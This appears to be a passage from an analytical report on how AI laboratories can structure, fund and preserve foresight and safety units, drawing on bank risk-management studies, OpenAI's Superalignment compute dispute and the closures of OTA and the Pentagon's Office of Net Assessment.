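The main advantage of embedding forecasters in teams is that they learn of plans earlier. If an embedded forecaster hears in February that a team wants its model to run code unattended, the team can still change the design easily. A central unit that first reads about the feature in a June launch document can only ask for a delay. A laboratory could narrow this gap by giving central staff the right to attend planning meetings and see test results, but they would still miss the team's informal conversations.

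Embedded staff also understand the work better. They can tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacks the ability or because someone set up the test badly. But they tend to pick up the team's assumptions too, and after two years an embedded specialist may care as much about the launch date as the rest of the team does.

Another argument for embedding, that colleagues may resent an embedded specialist less than an outside inspector, is weaker than it looks. The risk managers at the British bank Saxon became influential by building useful tools with managers, so a separate group can also win cooperation. A team may also get on well with its specialist because the specialist no longer objects to anything.

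OpenAI chose to embed its safety researchers in May 2024, when the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned and the company folded the team into its broader research efforts (Goldman 2024). Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI preferred this to keeping the researchers "cloistered", but grants that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it merged safety and research.

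### Why keep them apart

Staff find it easier to report bad news about a project if the project's manager does not set their pay. But separating a team from the projects it reviews does not guarantee it executive support. OpenAI's Superalignment was a separate team with a famous co-founder as one of its leaders. Its other leader, Jan Leike, wanted it to be a check on the researchers who developed OpenAI's models. Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike complained the team got neither enough resources nor enough say over the company's work.

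Separation also lets somebody add up the risks across teams. If five product teams each accept a 2% chance of a serious incident, and the risks are independent, the laboratory faces an almost 10% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵). Other dangers appear only in combination, for instance when one team gives a model access to email and another lets it make payments.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on financial firms whose senior managers underestimated their exposure to risky American mortgages. The managers knew about the mortgages on their firms' own books but missed further exposure through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities.

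Supporters of embedding can reply that one analyst could add up reports from specialists in every team. That works if the teams use the same definitions and report bad news, but a team that expects a high number to delay its launch has a reason to underreport.

### Specialists with two managers

In a mixed design, specialists work inside the teams but also report to the head of a central unit. The aim is to keep the early access that embedded staff have without making them fully dependent on their team.

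Whether a second manager is worth adding depends on how much embedded staff hold back. Suppose embedded staff notice 80% of serious problems, while a central unit notices 50% and reports 90% of those. The central unit then reports 45% of all serious problems, and embedded staff do better only if they report more than 56% of what they notice (0.45 / 0.80). If a second manager raises their reporting rate from 50% to 75%, executives hear about 60% of serious problems instead of 40%.

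If the team's manager writes the specialist's annual review and the central head only chairs a monthly call, the specialist has only one manager in practice. A better division is for the team's manager to set daily tasks while the central head hires, reviews and sets pay. Specialists should also be able to send findings to both managers at once without asking permission, and to move teams every couple of years so they don't become too attached to one product.

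This design has drawbacks even when it works. If ten specialists each spend one day a week with the central unit, the teams lose the equivalent of two full-time people. Each manager may assume the other is watching a problem. During a launch, the team's manager is there in person and the central head isn't, so the specialist's day with the central unit is likely to be the first thing dropped. When the two managers disagree, someone above both has to decide, which again raises the question of who that should be.

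### What bank studies measured

AI laboratories are too few and too secretive for a statistical comparison of reporting lines, so the best available data come from banks. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) notes that failures of governance and risk management became a leading explanation of the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and researchers looked for differences between banks.

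Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual filings between 1994 and 2009 they built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. It combines six measures, and the first four concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the whole bank:

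- whether the bank has one
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- that person's pay in relation to the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average

A statistical method called principal component analysis sets the weights, so the researchers did not have to choose them. Pay serves as a crude but measurable proxy for power.

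The study's main outcome is tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across all banks and years. Within the same bank over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 13.2% lower tail risk the following year. For an average bank, that means a loss of about 4.1% on those days instead of 4.7%. The difference was only 5.4% when the comparison was not limited to changes within each bank. In a separate analysis of the crisis, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans.

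A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, so the officer may not have caused the lower risk. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in caution, but not a change in caution that affects both risk-taking and hiring. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much the index had risen at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. A change in one bank's caution cannot explain what its peers did, and the link with lower tail risk remained.

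This test is clever but not decisive. Congress lifted some restrictions on banks' business in 1999, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways that had nothing to do with risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate. They claim only that changes in risk appetite cannot account for the whole result.

Two of their smaller findings are discouraging for a foresight unit. The banks that suffered most in 1998 did not strengthen risk management afterwards any more than other banks did. Banks with a high index had better share returns only during the crisis years. In other years investors did not detectably reward it, much as voters did not reward preparedness.

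The index also leaves out whom the risk officer reports to. When the researchers analysed its parts separately, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the quality of the board committee, and higher profitability with the officer's relative pay. Neither part alone was significantly associated with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. The study therefore does not show which single feature a laboratory should copy.

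### Thirteen risk officers

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on 372 American banks, but had data on reporting lines for only 85 of the larger ones. In 2006, seven of those 85 had a chief risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive.

Between July 2007 and December 2008 the 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value. After controlling for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues found that returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Return on equity showed the same pattern. Simply having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference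 to share returns.

They attribute this to a conflict of interest. The chief executive wants sales, assets and profits to grow, while the risk officer wants to limit the risks taken to get there. When the two disagree, a risk officer who reports to the chief executive usually loses. They recommend that both report to the board, and accept that this may reduce profits in normal times.

The gap between the two groups is suspiciously large. At 52 points, it is twice the average loss of the whole sample, and reporting lines are unlikely to explain all of it. The model has 16 explanatory variables and only 85 banks, so chance could have a large effect on the estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 41 points for the board group and from almost zero to about 55 for the chief executive group, and even these ranges assume that the model is right. With seven banks in a group,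 a single bank that lost 80% instead of 10% would lower the group's average return by ten points.

The comparison group is also mixed. At least 20 of the 31 banks with a risk officer on the executive board had one who reported to neither the board nor the chief executive, and other banks in the group may have had no such officer at all. Banks that chose to have their risk officer report to the board may have been more careful in ways the data do not capture. Aebi and colleagues say they found no valid way to correct for this statistically.

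The results on risk committees suggest that how often a committee meets matters more than whether a bank has one. In the main model, having a committee lowered the expected return by 31 points, while each meeting in 2006 raised it by about 5. On those figures, a committee had to meet more than six times a year to be better than none (0.307 / 0.048 ≈ 6.4). Only 20 of the banks had a committee, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

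### Why a laboratory is not a bank

Both studies measure losses to shareholders. A dangerous model could harm millions of people who own no shares in the laboratory while its investors lose little, so a reporting line that protects shareholders protects the public only where their interests overlap.

Foresight staff may find it harder to persuade a board than a bank's risk officer would. The risk officer works with quantities that the bank can count every day, such as loans and trading positions, while foresight staff have to argue about abilities that no model has yet shown. Board members who can read a balance sheet also may not understand a test of a model's hacking skills.

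The conflict of interest that Aebi and colleagues describe applies more readily to AI laboratories than their percentages do. A chief executive racing to release the next model has at least as strong a reason to postpone bad news as a bank's chief executive in a mortgage boom. But a board can share the chief executive's enthusiasm. In the same bank data, a larger proportion of independent directors was never associated with significantly better returns during the crisis, and in some versions of the model it was associated with worse ones. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks to take the risks. Reporting to the board helps a foresight unit if the directors want to hear about risk and can find out when managers have withheld it.

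### Where the money comes from

A unit that can report directly to the board can still lose its staff at the next budget review. How easily that can happen depends on which of four kinds of funding the unit has. The example used here is a unit that costs $5 million a year.

Most units probably depend on discretionary money that an executive renews each year. If each annual review carries a 15% chance of closure, a unit has a 20% chance of surviving ten reviews (0.85¹⁰). A three-year budget needs only three renewals in a decade. Even if the risk of closure at each renewal doubles to 30%, the unit's chance of surviving all three is 34% (0.70³). A longer budget also gives slow work more time to produce something before anyone asks for results.

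A foresight unit might get a fixed share of the research budget, such as 0.5% of $1 billion. Its funding then grows with the research it has to monitor, and nobody needs to argue for it each year. The dispute moves to what counts as research and what counts as foresight. If the finance department reclassifies $400 million of research as infrastructure, the unit loses $2 million even though the percentage has not changed. Managers can also keep the percentage but count other activities towards it.

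Under a system of charges to business units, product teams pay for the studies they order. A manager who has paid for a study will probably read it, so this method ties the work to decisions. It fails for dangers that many teams share. Suppose a study costs $500,000 and would save each of ten teams $100,000. The company would save twice what it spent, but no single team has a reason to buy the study. A team that dislikes a finding can also spend its money elsewhere the next year. The company could make the payments compulsory, but they would then amount to a fixed share.

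An endowment is the hardest kind of funding to take away. At a return of 4%, a fund of $125 million pays $5 million a year, even if the chief executive dislikes the unit's latest report. But if the unit's costs rise by 10% a year, that income covers only half of them after about seven years. More importantly, an endowment does not give the unit a seat at the meeting where executives approve a model, and without that seat the unit ends up like Horizon at Laboratory B.

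A sensible combination would be funding work on risks that belong to no single team from a fixed share of the budget, and charging a team for studies that it alone wants. In an AI laboratory, the unit also needs computing power to test large models. Executives often ration this separately from money, so a unit can have its salaries secured for years and still have to wait for chips.

### The promise of 20%

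The best-known attempt to guarantee computing power, or "compute", came from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company founded Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Superalignment was a safety research team, not a foresight unit, but its experience with compute applies to both. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the new team the company's main bet in basic research and said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

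The wording specifies little beyond a percentage. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and therefore owed 20, or 5 units a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, those 5 units would be 20% of its use in the first year, then 10%, 5% and 2.5%. If OpenAI had instead promised 20% of all the compute it used over the four years, it would have owed 75 units. Many readers could easily have mistaken the smaller promise for the larger one.

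Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. They routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team therefore had to compete for compute with the projects it was supposed to be a check on.

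One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until July 2026 without breaking its promise, and nobody could have proved a breach before July 2027.

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its compute. Another source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, and people close to a disbanded team may well have a grievance. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to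 Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. This supports the sources' account, although Kahn and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people.

In July 2024, U.S. senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research and, if it wasn't, what percentage it did dedicate. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI maintained that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024), OpenAI spoke of "at least 20%" for company-wide safety efforts.

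The original announcement partly supports this reading, since it mentions contributions from many teams. But it also presents the compute and the new team together, and Superalignment's staff evidently expected to receive most of it. The company-wide version is even harder to check because OpenAI decides which work counts as safety. That might include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or work that mainly makes a product more reliable. Neither answer lets anyone calculate how much compute safety research had received by then.

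A delivery rule would have settled most of this in advance. It would state the amount of computing in hours on a particular type of chip, since an hour on the oldest hardware provides less computation than an hour on the newest. It would also name the recipient, set a quantity for each quarter and let unused hours carry over. If an executive refused a request within that quantity, the refusal would go to the board in writing within, say, 14 days, and someone outside the research department would publish the running total. OpenAI could still have dissolved the team under such a rule, but it would have had to say who would receive the remaining hours.

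## What happens to foresight units when leaders change

An executive's promise of staff or computing power is only loosely binding, and a successor is even less bound by it. A change of chief executive, a change of the unit's sponsor and a change of the unit's head each threaten the unit in a different way.

### Five routes to closure

| Route | What goes wrong | What an outsider should see |
| --- | --- | --- |
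| Loss of the sponsor | No other executive defends the unit | It loses meetings and money gradually, often without an announcement |
| Cost review | The new leader wants savings everywhere | Comparable departments shrink by similar proportions |
| Association with the predecessor | The new leader treats the unit as a symbol of the old leadership | A new name or public attacks, while much of the work continues |
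| Conflict with the new strategy | The unit's questions or methods do not suit the new leader | Money moves to other analysis |
| Loss of the founding head | Nobody else has the skill or standing to replace the head | Decline starts when the head leaves, even under the same chief executive |

These routes often combine. A leader can also cite cost as the reason for any closure, because doing so avoids criticizing anyone's work. The size of the cut relative to cuts elsewhere is usually better evidence of the real reason than the announcement.

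### How long half of the units last

Suppose a unit has a 15% chance of a leadership change each year. If the change comes, the unit has a 40% chance of closing that year, and otherwise a 5% chance. Its yearly chance of closure is then:

0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1025

At a closure rate of 10.25% a year, half of such units close within about 6.4 years (ln 0.5 / ln(1 − 0.1025)). Leadership changes account for 59% of the closures (0.06 / 0.1025), although they happen in fewer than one year in six.

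If preparation cuts the 40% risk to 20%, the yearly chance of closure falls to 7.25% and half the units last at least 9.2 years or so. Halving the 5% risk in ordinary years instead would bring that figure to only about 8.2 years. With these invented figures, a unit gains more from halving the risk that comes with a new leader than from halving the risk in ordinary years.

The 15% covers only one post, but a unit depends on its chief executive, its sponsor and its own head. If each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves is 39% (1 − 0.85³). If any departure raised the risk of closure to 40%, half the units would close within about 3.4 years.

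### Cuts that go deeper than a cost review

Jack Welch became chief executive of General Electric in 1981 and inherited one of the most admired planning staffs in American business. By 1984 he had cut the central planning group from 58 people to 33 and removed many more planners from the divisions. Besides doing foresight work, the group ran the company's planning cycle.

Welch was cutting almost everywhere. General Electric's workforce fell from about 411,000 at the end of 1980 to about 299,000 at the end of 1985, a drop of 27%, partly because he sold businesses. The central planning group had shrunk by 43%, so savings alone probably do not explain its losses. Welch complained that planning had started as fresh thinking and turned into ever thicker books, and he wanted the managers who ran the businesses to make strategy themselves. This suggests that the group conflicted with his way of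 running the company, but the figures do not prove it, because a chief executive who only wanted a smaller headquarters would have made much the same cuts.

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began advising Congress on scientific and technical questions in 1974, under a 1972 law. Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994, and the new majority ended the office's funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the law, so OTA is still authorized but has no staff or money.

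OTA cost a little over $20 million a year. The same Congress cut the budget of its audit office by about a quarter over two years, a severe cut that nonetheless left the audit office working. Republican members of the House called OTA wasteful, but also hostile to their party's interests. The second complaint fits association with the previous leadership better than it fits a cost review. (Abolishing a whole agency also let the new majority show voters that it was willing to cut Congress's own spending, which it could not have shown as clearly by trimming ten agencies.)

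Most of OTA's many sponsors lost their power on the same day. Its main customers were the chairs of congressional committees, and the election ended 40 years of Democratic control of the House and replaced every chair there. Until then, OTA had seemed well protected against the loss of a sponsor, since its governing board had equal numbers of members from both parties.

### Fifty years at the Pentagon

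The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA) compared American military strength with that of other countries to identify future threats and opportunities. Its founding director, Andrew Marshall, served from November 1973 to January 2015, according to the Department of Defense's list of office-holders, *Key Officials* (2026). The post of defence secretary changed hands 17 times between his appointment and March 2025, not counting acting secretaries, and only the last change led to the office's closure.

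One closure in 17 changes is about 6%. That record is consistent with a true risk anywhere from close to zero to about 29%, but is hard to reconcile with the 40% in the invented example. A unit with a 40% risk at each change would survive 16 of them about three times in 10,000 (0.6¹⁶). But people write about ONA because it lasted, so it is not a typical unit. A list of similar offices that closed at the first change of secretary would give a much higher figure.

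The office's influence rose and fell with its access to the secretary, but for most of ONA's history a loss of influence did not lead to closure. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, while other secretaries had different priorities or a weaker relationship with the director, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025).

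The office's small size and obscurity probably helped. It had about a dozen staff and cost $10–20 million a year, and some of its secret studies went to only one or two readers. A secretary who had no use for ONA could easily ignore it. The office also had past successes. *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, a friendly account by former staff member Krepinevich, credits one of its assessments with a part in the 1981 decision to revive the B-1 bomber. But by 2025 that decision was 44 years old, too old to influence a new secretary's view of the office's current work.

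### Why the seventeenth change was different

Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in January 2025 and on 13 March ordered ONA closed. He moved its civilian staff to other jobs, sent its military officers back to their services and cancelled its contracts. He also gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025).

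Saving money is a poor explanation for closing the office. The Independent mentions a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year, but that is about 0.002% of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. A leader concerned only with cost would also not have needed a plan to rebuild the office. Small Wars Journal (2025) reprinted the official statement, in which spokesman Sean Parnell called for an office aligned with the department's strategic priorities.

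That wording suggests a conflict over strategy, which may have been about how far ahead to look. Critics had long complained that ONA neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats, and Hegseth wanted to deliver weapons faster. The conflict was not about the choice of rival. The office had recently worked on how the United States might fight a war with China, and few people in Washington doubted that the subject mattered.

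In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, Yang (2025) thinks the closure was partly political. He points to a Pentagon post that linked the office to what it called the "Russian collusion hoax". Years earlier, the office had paid for studies by an academic who was also an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, had repeatedly questioned the office's spending and called the office "wasteful and ineffective" when Hegseth closed it.

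Unlike cost or strategy, Yang's explanation accounts for why Hegseth acted against such a small office within seven weeks of taking up his post. It also shows how an office can become associated with a new leader's predecessor. Marshall had worked for presidents of both parties, yet one set of old contracts was enough to connect ONA with Trump's opponents. Still, a new secretary could have disliked both the contracts and the office's long time horizon, and the public evidence cannot show which mattered more.

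Hegseth's later decisions also suggest that he did not simply want to shrink the department. In June 2026 he put most of the Pentagon's drone programmes under a powerful new office that reports to his deputy, and he exempted its staff from hiring freezes and job cuts, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). The drone office buys weapons and is not a foresight unit, but it resembles a new unit with an enthusiastic sponsor. Hegseth granted these privileges by memo, and another secretary could withdraw them the same way.

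### What followed the closure

Hegseth reopened ONA with a smaller budget and lower standing, according to press reports in October 2025. Yet in April 2026 the Department of Defense still listed the director's post among its disestablished positions, with nobody after James Baker, who lost the job in March 2025. The list may have been out of date, or the office may have returned without a director who advises the secretary personally, in which case it has not regained its former access.

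The office's budget is also hard to establish. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a commercial summary of government budget papers, includes a line for its research in fiscal year 2026. That line gives a planned amount, which may not have been spent, and officials may have written the plans before the closure.

Hegseth treated another of the Pentagon's critics differently. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that in May 2025 he ordered cuts at the office that oversees tests of major weapons, which Congress requires the Pentagon to have. He left it 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo attributed the cuts to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The word "non-statutory"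 suggests he cut as far as he thought the law allowed.

The cuts removed three-quarters of the testing office's 126 civilian jobs. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the changes reduced its capacity to oversee tests. C4ISRNET reported that by mid-2026 the office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route for buying weapons. The office kept its name and legal task but lost much of its ability to do the work. The comparison with ONA is loose because this office tests existing weapons, but the same leader cut both within three months.

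### A new name for the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Both countries then changed government, and both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

In the United States the change looks mainly like a break with the previous president. The institute came from Joe Biden's policy on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. Its director left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which suggests that the government did not object to the testing itself. It also gained the task of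 assessing foreign AI systems.

The British case fits a change of strategy better. Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Ministers then renamed it the AI Security Institute, directed it towards national security and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Since they waited seven months, they were probably not rushing to remove a Conservative creation.

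By renaming a unit, a new leader can claim it as their own and keep the people who know how to do the work. The staff may find this an acceptable compromise, but the new name can also narrow what they work on. Researchers at a security institute can easily justify studying hacking, but they will find it harder to justify studying how people come to depend on AI for advice, even if the unit's old mandate would have covered that.

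The five senses of survival separate these cases more clearly than the announcements do.

| Unit | Name | Staff | Own budget | Access to decisions | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Electric's planning group | kept at first | cut by 43% | smaller | reduced | largely passed to business managers |
| OTA | lost | lost | lost | lost | partly resumed by the audit office from 2002 |
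| ONA | lost, then restored | reassigned | lost, then restored at a lower level | apparently reduced | interrupted |
| US AI institute | changed | director left | kept | kept in a new role | redirected |
| British AI institute | changed | largely kept | kept | kept | narrowed |

When a foresight unit closes, its work can take years to resume. The audit office did not begin producing technology assessments for Congress until seven years after OTA closed, and by then most of OTA's specialists had found other work.

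### When the founding head leaves

A unit can also lose its leader while everyone above it stays. In October 2001 Rumsfeld set up an Office of Force Transformation at the Pentagon to promote new ways of fighting, and its director reported directly to him and his deputy. The first director, Arthur Cebrowski, left in early 2005. The Pentagon closed the office on 1 October 2006 and divided its functions between two larger departments.

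Rumsfeld was still secretary on that day, so the unit did not close because it lost its sponsor. It may have closed because it lost its founding head, though Rumsfeld may also have decided that the larger departments were ready to take over the work. A smaller example shows the effect of losing a head more clearly. The Pentagon created the post of assistant secretary for policy and plans in July 1993, and Graham Allison took it up in August. The Pentagon abolished the post when he left the following March, according to the Department of Defense.

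ONA survived its founder's retirement. Andrew May served as acting director for four months after Marshall left, and then Baker, a retired Air Force colonel, led the office for almost ten years. Marshall had been in charge for 41 years, so his departure was a severe test of whether the office depended on him.

It is less certain whether the office's task survived as well. Lawrence (2025), in *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment*, writes that ONA under Marshall produced a lot of analysis but no net assessments, the comparisons of opposing forces that gave the office its name. He had heard rumours that staff of the Joint Chiefs, the country's senior military officers, took over that work, and he understood that Baker was supposed to bring the office back to it. Lawrence is a military analyst whose institute once did a study for Marshall, and he presents part of this as hearsay. The Independent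 likewise describes the 2015 change of director as an attempt to turn the office towards nearer threats.

If Lawrence is right, a long-serving founder can protect a unit's budget but also endanger its task. Nobody could easily tell Marshall that his office had stopped doing what its mandate required. His departure gave the Pentagon a chance to correct that.

The Society and Technology Research Group at the German carmaker Daimler did not depend on any single leader. Daimler founded the group in Berlin in 1979. By 2006 it had been through five changes of chief executive and a merger with Chrysler, and it was still operating after the two companies separated in 2007. The group belonged to the research division but carried out projects for other departments, including product development and strategy, so those departments had their own reasons to want it, whoever was running the company.

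A unit with a 40% risk of closure at each change of leader would have survived all five changes only 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and one with a 20% risk about a third of the time (0.8⁵). So Daimler's group probably faced a lower risk than in the invented example. But the group, like Shell's scenario team, is known because it lasted. If a dozen such units existed and the rest were forgotten, one survivor would be unsurprising even at a risk of 40%.

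### US federal foresight since 2025

ONA's closure was part of a wider decline. According to a 2025 report by the Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance, 73% of the US government's foresight units lost funding, staff or influence, and 15% closed. Toffler Associates' *When the Future Becomes the Present* repeats these figures but doesn't give the number of units or the method behind them.

In the 73%, a unit that lost one post out of 20 counts the same as a unit whose director no longer meets the head of the agency. "Influence" presumably reflects the opinion of staff, who had good reason to be pessimistic in 2025. The alliance campaigns for foresight and Toffler Associates sells advice on it, so both benefit if readers find the figures alarming.

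The 15% is more informative, because people can usually agree on whether a unit still exists. All federal agencies answered to a new president from January 2025, so the figure gives a rough idea of the risk of closure when the top leader changes. With 15% in place of the invented 40%, the earlier calculation gives a lower yearly risk of 6.5%, and half the units close within about 10.3 years. The true share may be higher than 15%, since closed units have nobody left to answer a survey. The share may also be higher than after an ordinary change of president, because the new administration was cutting the civil service generally.

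Some agencies invested more in foresight instead. Toffler Associates names the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard, the Department of Veterans Affairs, Congress's audit office and one directorate of the Joint Staff. The audit office answers to Congress, but the others were under the same president as the units that closed, so a new president's attitude to foresight cannot explain the whole pattern. Agency heads evidently had some freedom to choose, and a unit's standing with its own agency may have mattered as much as the change at the White House. By contrast, one participant in the alliance's survey described an organisation so occupied with surviving that it had no capacity left for planning.

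### Preparing for a successor

Practitioners recommend four ways to prepare for a change of leader: finding several sponsors, working early on the new leader's own questions, training a deputy who can take over, and placing former members in jobs with direct responsibility for products or operations. The case histories provide some support for working on the new leader's questions, mixed evidence on sponsors and deputies, and very little evidence on former members. None of this evidence compares units that prepared with similar units that did not.

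Shell's scenario team regained attention after its new head interviewed the company's leaders in 1988, and ONA was most influential when Marshall worked on problems Rumsfeld cared about. In both cases, the leaders may have been more open to foresight for other reasons. A unit could collect a new chief executive's public statements, choose one question the executive must soon decide, and deliver a short answer within the first month. This would also give the executive a reason to meet the unit before the first budget review.

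This approach can tie a unit too closely to one leader. The Office of Force Transformation existed to advance Rumsfeld's agenda and did not outlast him. ONA served the same agenda but had other work, and continued under his successor. Two offices are not much evidence, but a unit that answers a new leader's questions should keep some work that a later leader would also want.

A second sponsor protects a unit only if the two sponsors are unlikely to leave together. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year and their departures are independent, the unit loses both in the same year 4% of the time (0.20²). If half of that 20% instead comes from a 10% chance that a new chief executive arrives and replaces both, the chance of losing both rises to about 11%. OTA was an extreme case, losing most of its powerful customers in one election.

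It is better for a foresight unit to have one sponsor in research and another in finance or on the board than two who are both close to the same chief executive. Shell's team had several protectors on the committee of managing directors, and they did not all leave at once. Daimler's group had customers in several departments, which may protect a unit for longer, because a department can still need the work after its manager changes.

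A trained deputy can keep a unit running while the organisation looks for a new head. May did this at ONA for four months, although the Pentagon then appointed someone else. The Office of Force Transformation also had an acting director after Cebrowski left, but it still closed. A trained deputy has the skills to run the unit, but the founder's standing with executives is harder to pass on. The founder can transfer some of it by sending the deputy to present findings alone, long before anyone plans to leave. Executives who have already relied on the deputy's judgement have less reason to treat the founder's departure as the end of the unit.

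Former members in line posts know what the unit can do and may have the authority to use it. ONA's alumni included James Roche, who became secretary of the Air Force under George W. Bush, and Krepinevich, who went on to lead a defence think tank. Krepinevich, other defence experts and Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, publicly defended the office in 2025 but did not prevent its closure. Their protests may have contributed to its return in October, but on the day he closed the office, Hegseth had also ordered a plan to rebuild it.

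The alumni best placed to help were probably those who still held budgets inside the Pentagon, but they also had the most to lose by arguing with a new secretary. Alumni of a foresight unit at an AI laboratory face a similar difficulty. However, a former forecaster who now runs a product team can request the unit's next threat model, pay for it and use it in a release decision without opposing anyone. This is safer than protesting after the unit is closed, and it means that a manager under the new leader would notice if the forecasts stopped.

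## What happened to foresight and risk units at AI laboratories

OpenAI has dissolved or dispersed several safety and foresight groups since 2024. Sam Altman has been chief executive since before any of these groups existed, apart from a few days in November 2023. A foresight unit at an AI laboratory can therefore lose support even without a new leader. Its head can fall out with executives, or the executives can change their minds about what the company needs.

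### OpenAI's units since 2023

The table covers four groups and one individual post. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| Unit or post | Dates | Head | Task | Early result | What ended or changed it | Where staff and task went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | First paper, December 2023 | Both heads resigned | Some staff moved to other teams, others left; research teams took over the task |
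| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | None known | Brundage resigned | Staff moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Promote OpenAI's mission | None known | OpenAI disbanded it | Seven staff moved to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist |
| Chief futurist | February 2026 to mid-August 2026 at the latest | Joshua Achiam | Study the future, judging by the title | None known | Achiam left | Unclear |
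| Preparedness | From 2023; whether it ended in July 2026 is in dispute | Aleksander Madry, then others, then Dylan Scandinaro | Assess whether models pose catastrophic risks | First Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | OpenAI divided the work by subject | Separate leaders for each subject; Scandinaro moved to another question |

Preparedness fits the definition of a foresight unit best, and AGI Readiness comes close. Superalignment did safety research, Mission Alignment worked mostly on internal matters, and the chief futurist was one person rather than a unit. All five are still worth comparing because the same few executives decided their staffing and funding.

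In December 2023, five months after OpenAI founded the Superalignment team, the team published an early result, a method that might let people supervise machines more intelligent than themselves, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed a member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a former member, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. On a Tuesday the following month, Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within hours of each other, and by that Friday the team no longer existed. Some of its members moved to several other teams, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, which cites CNBC.

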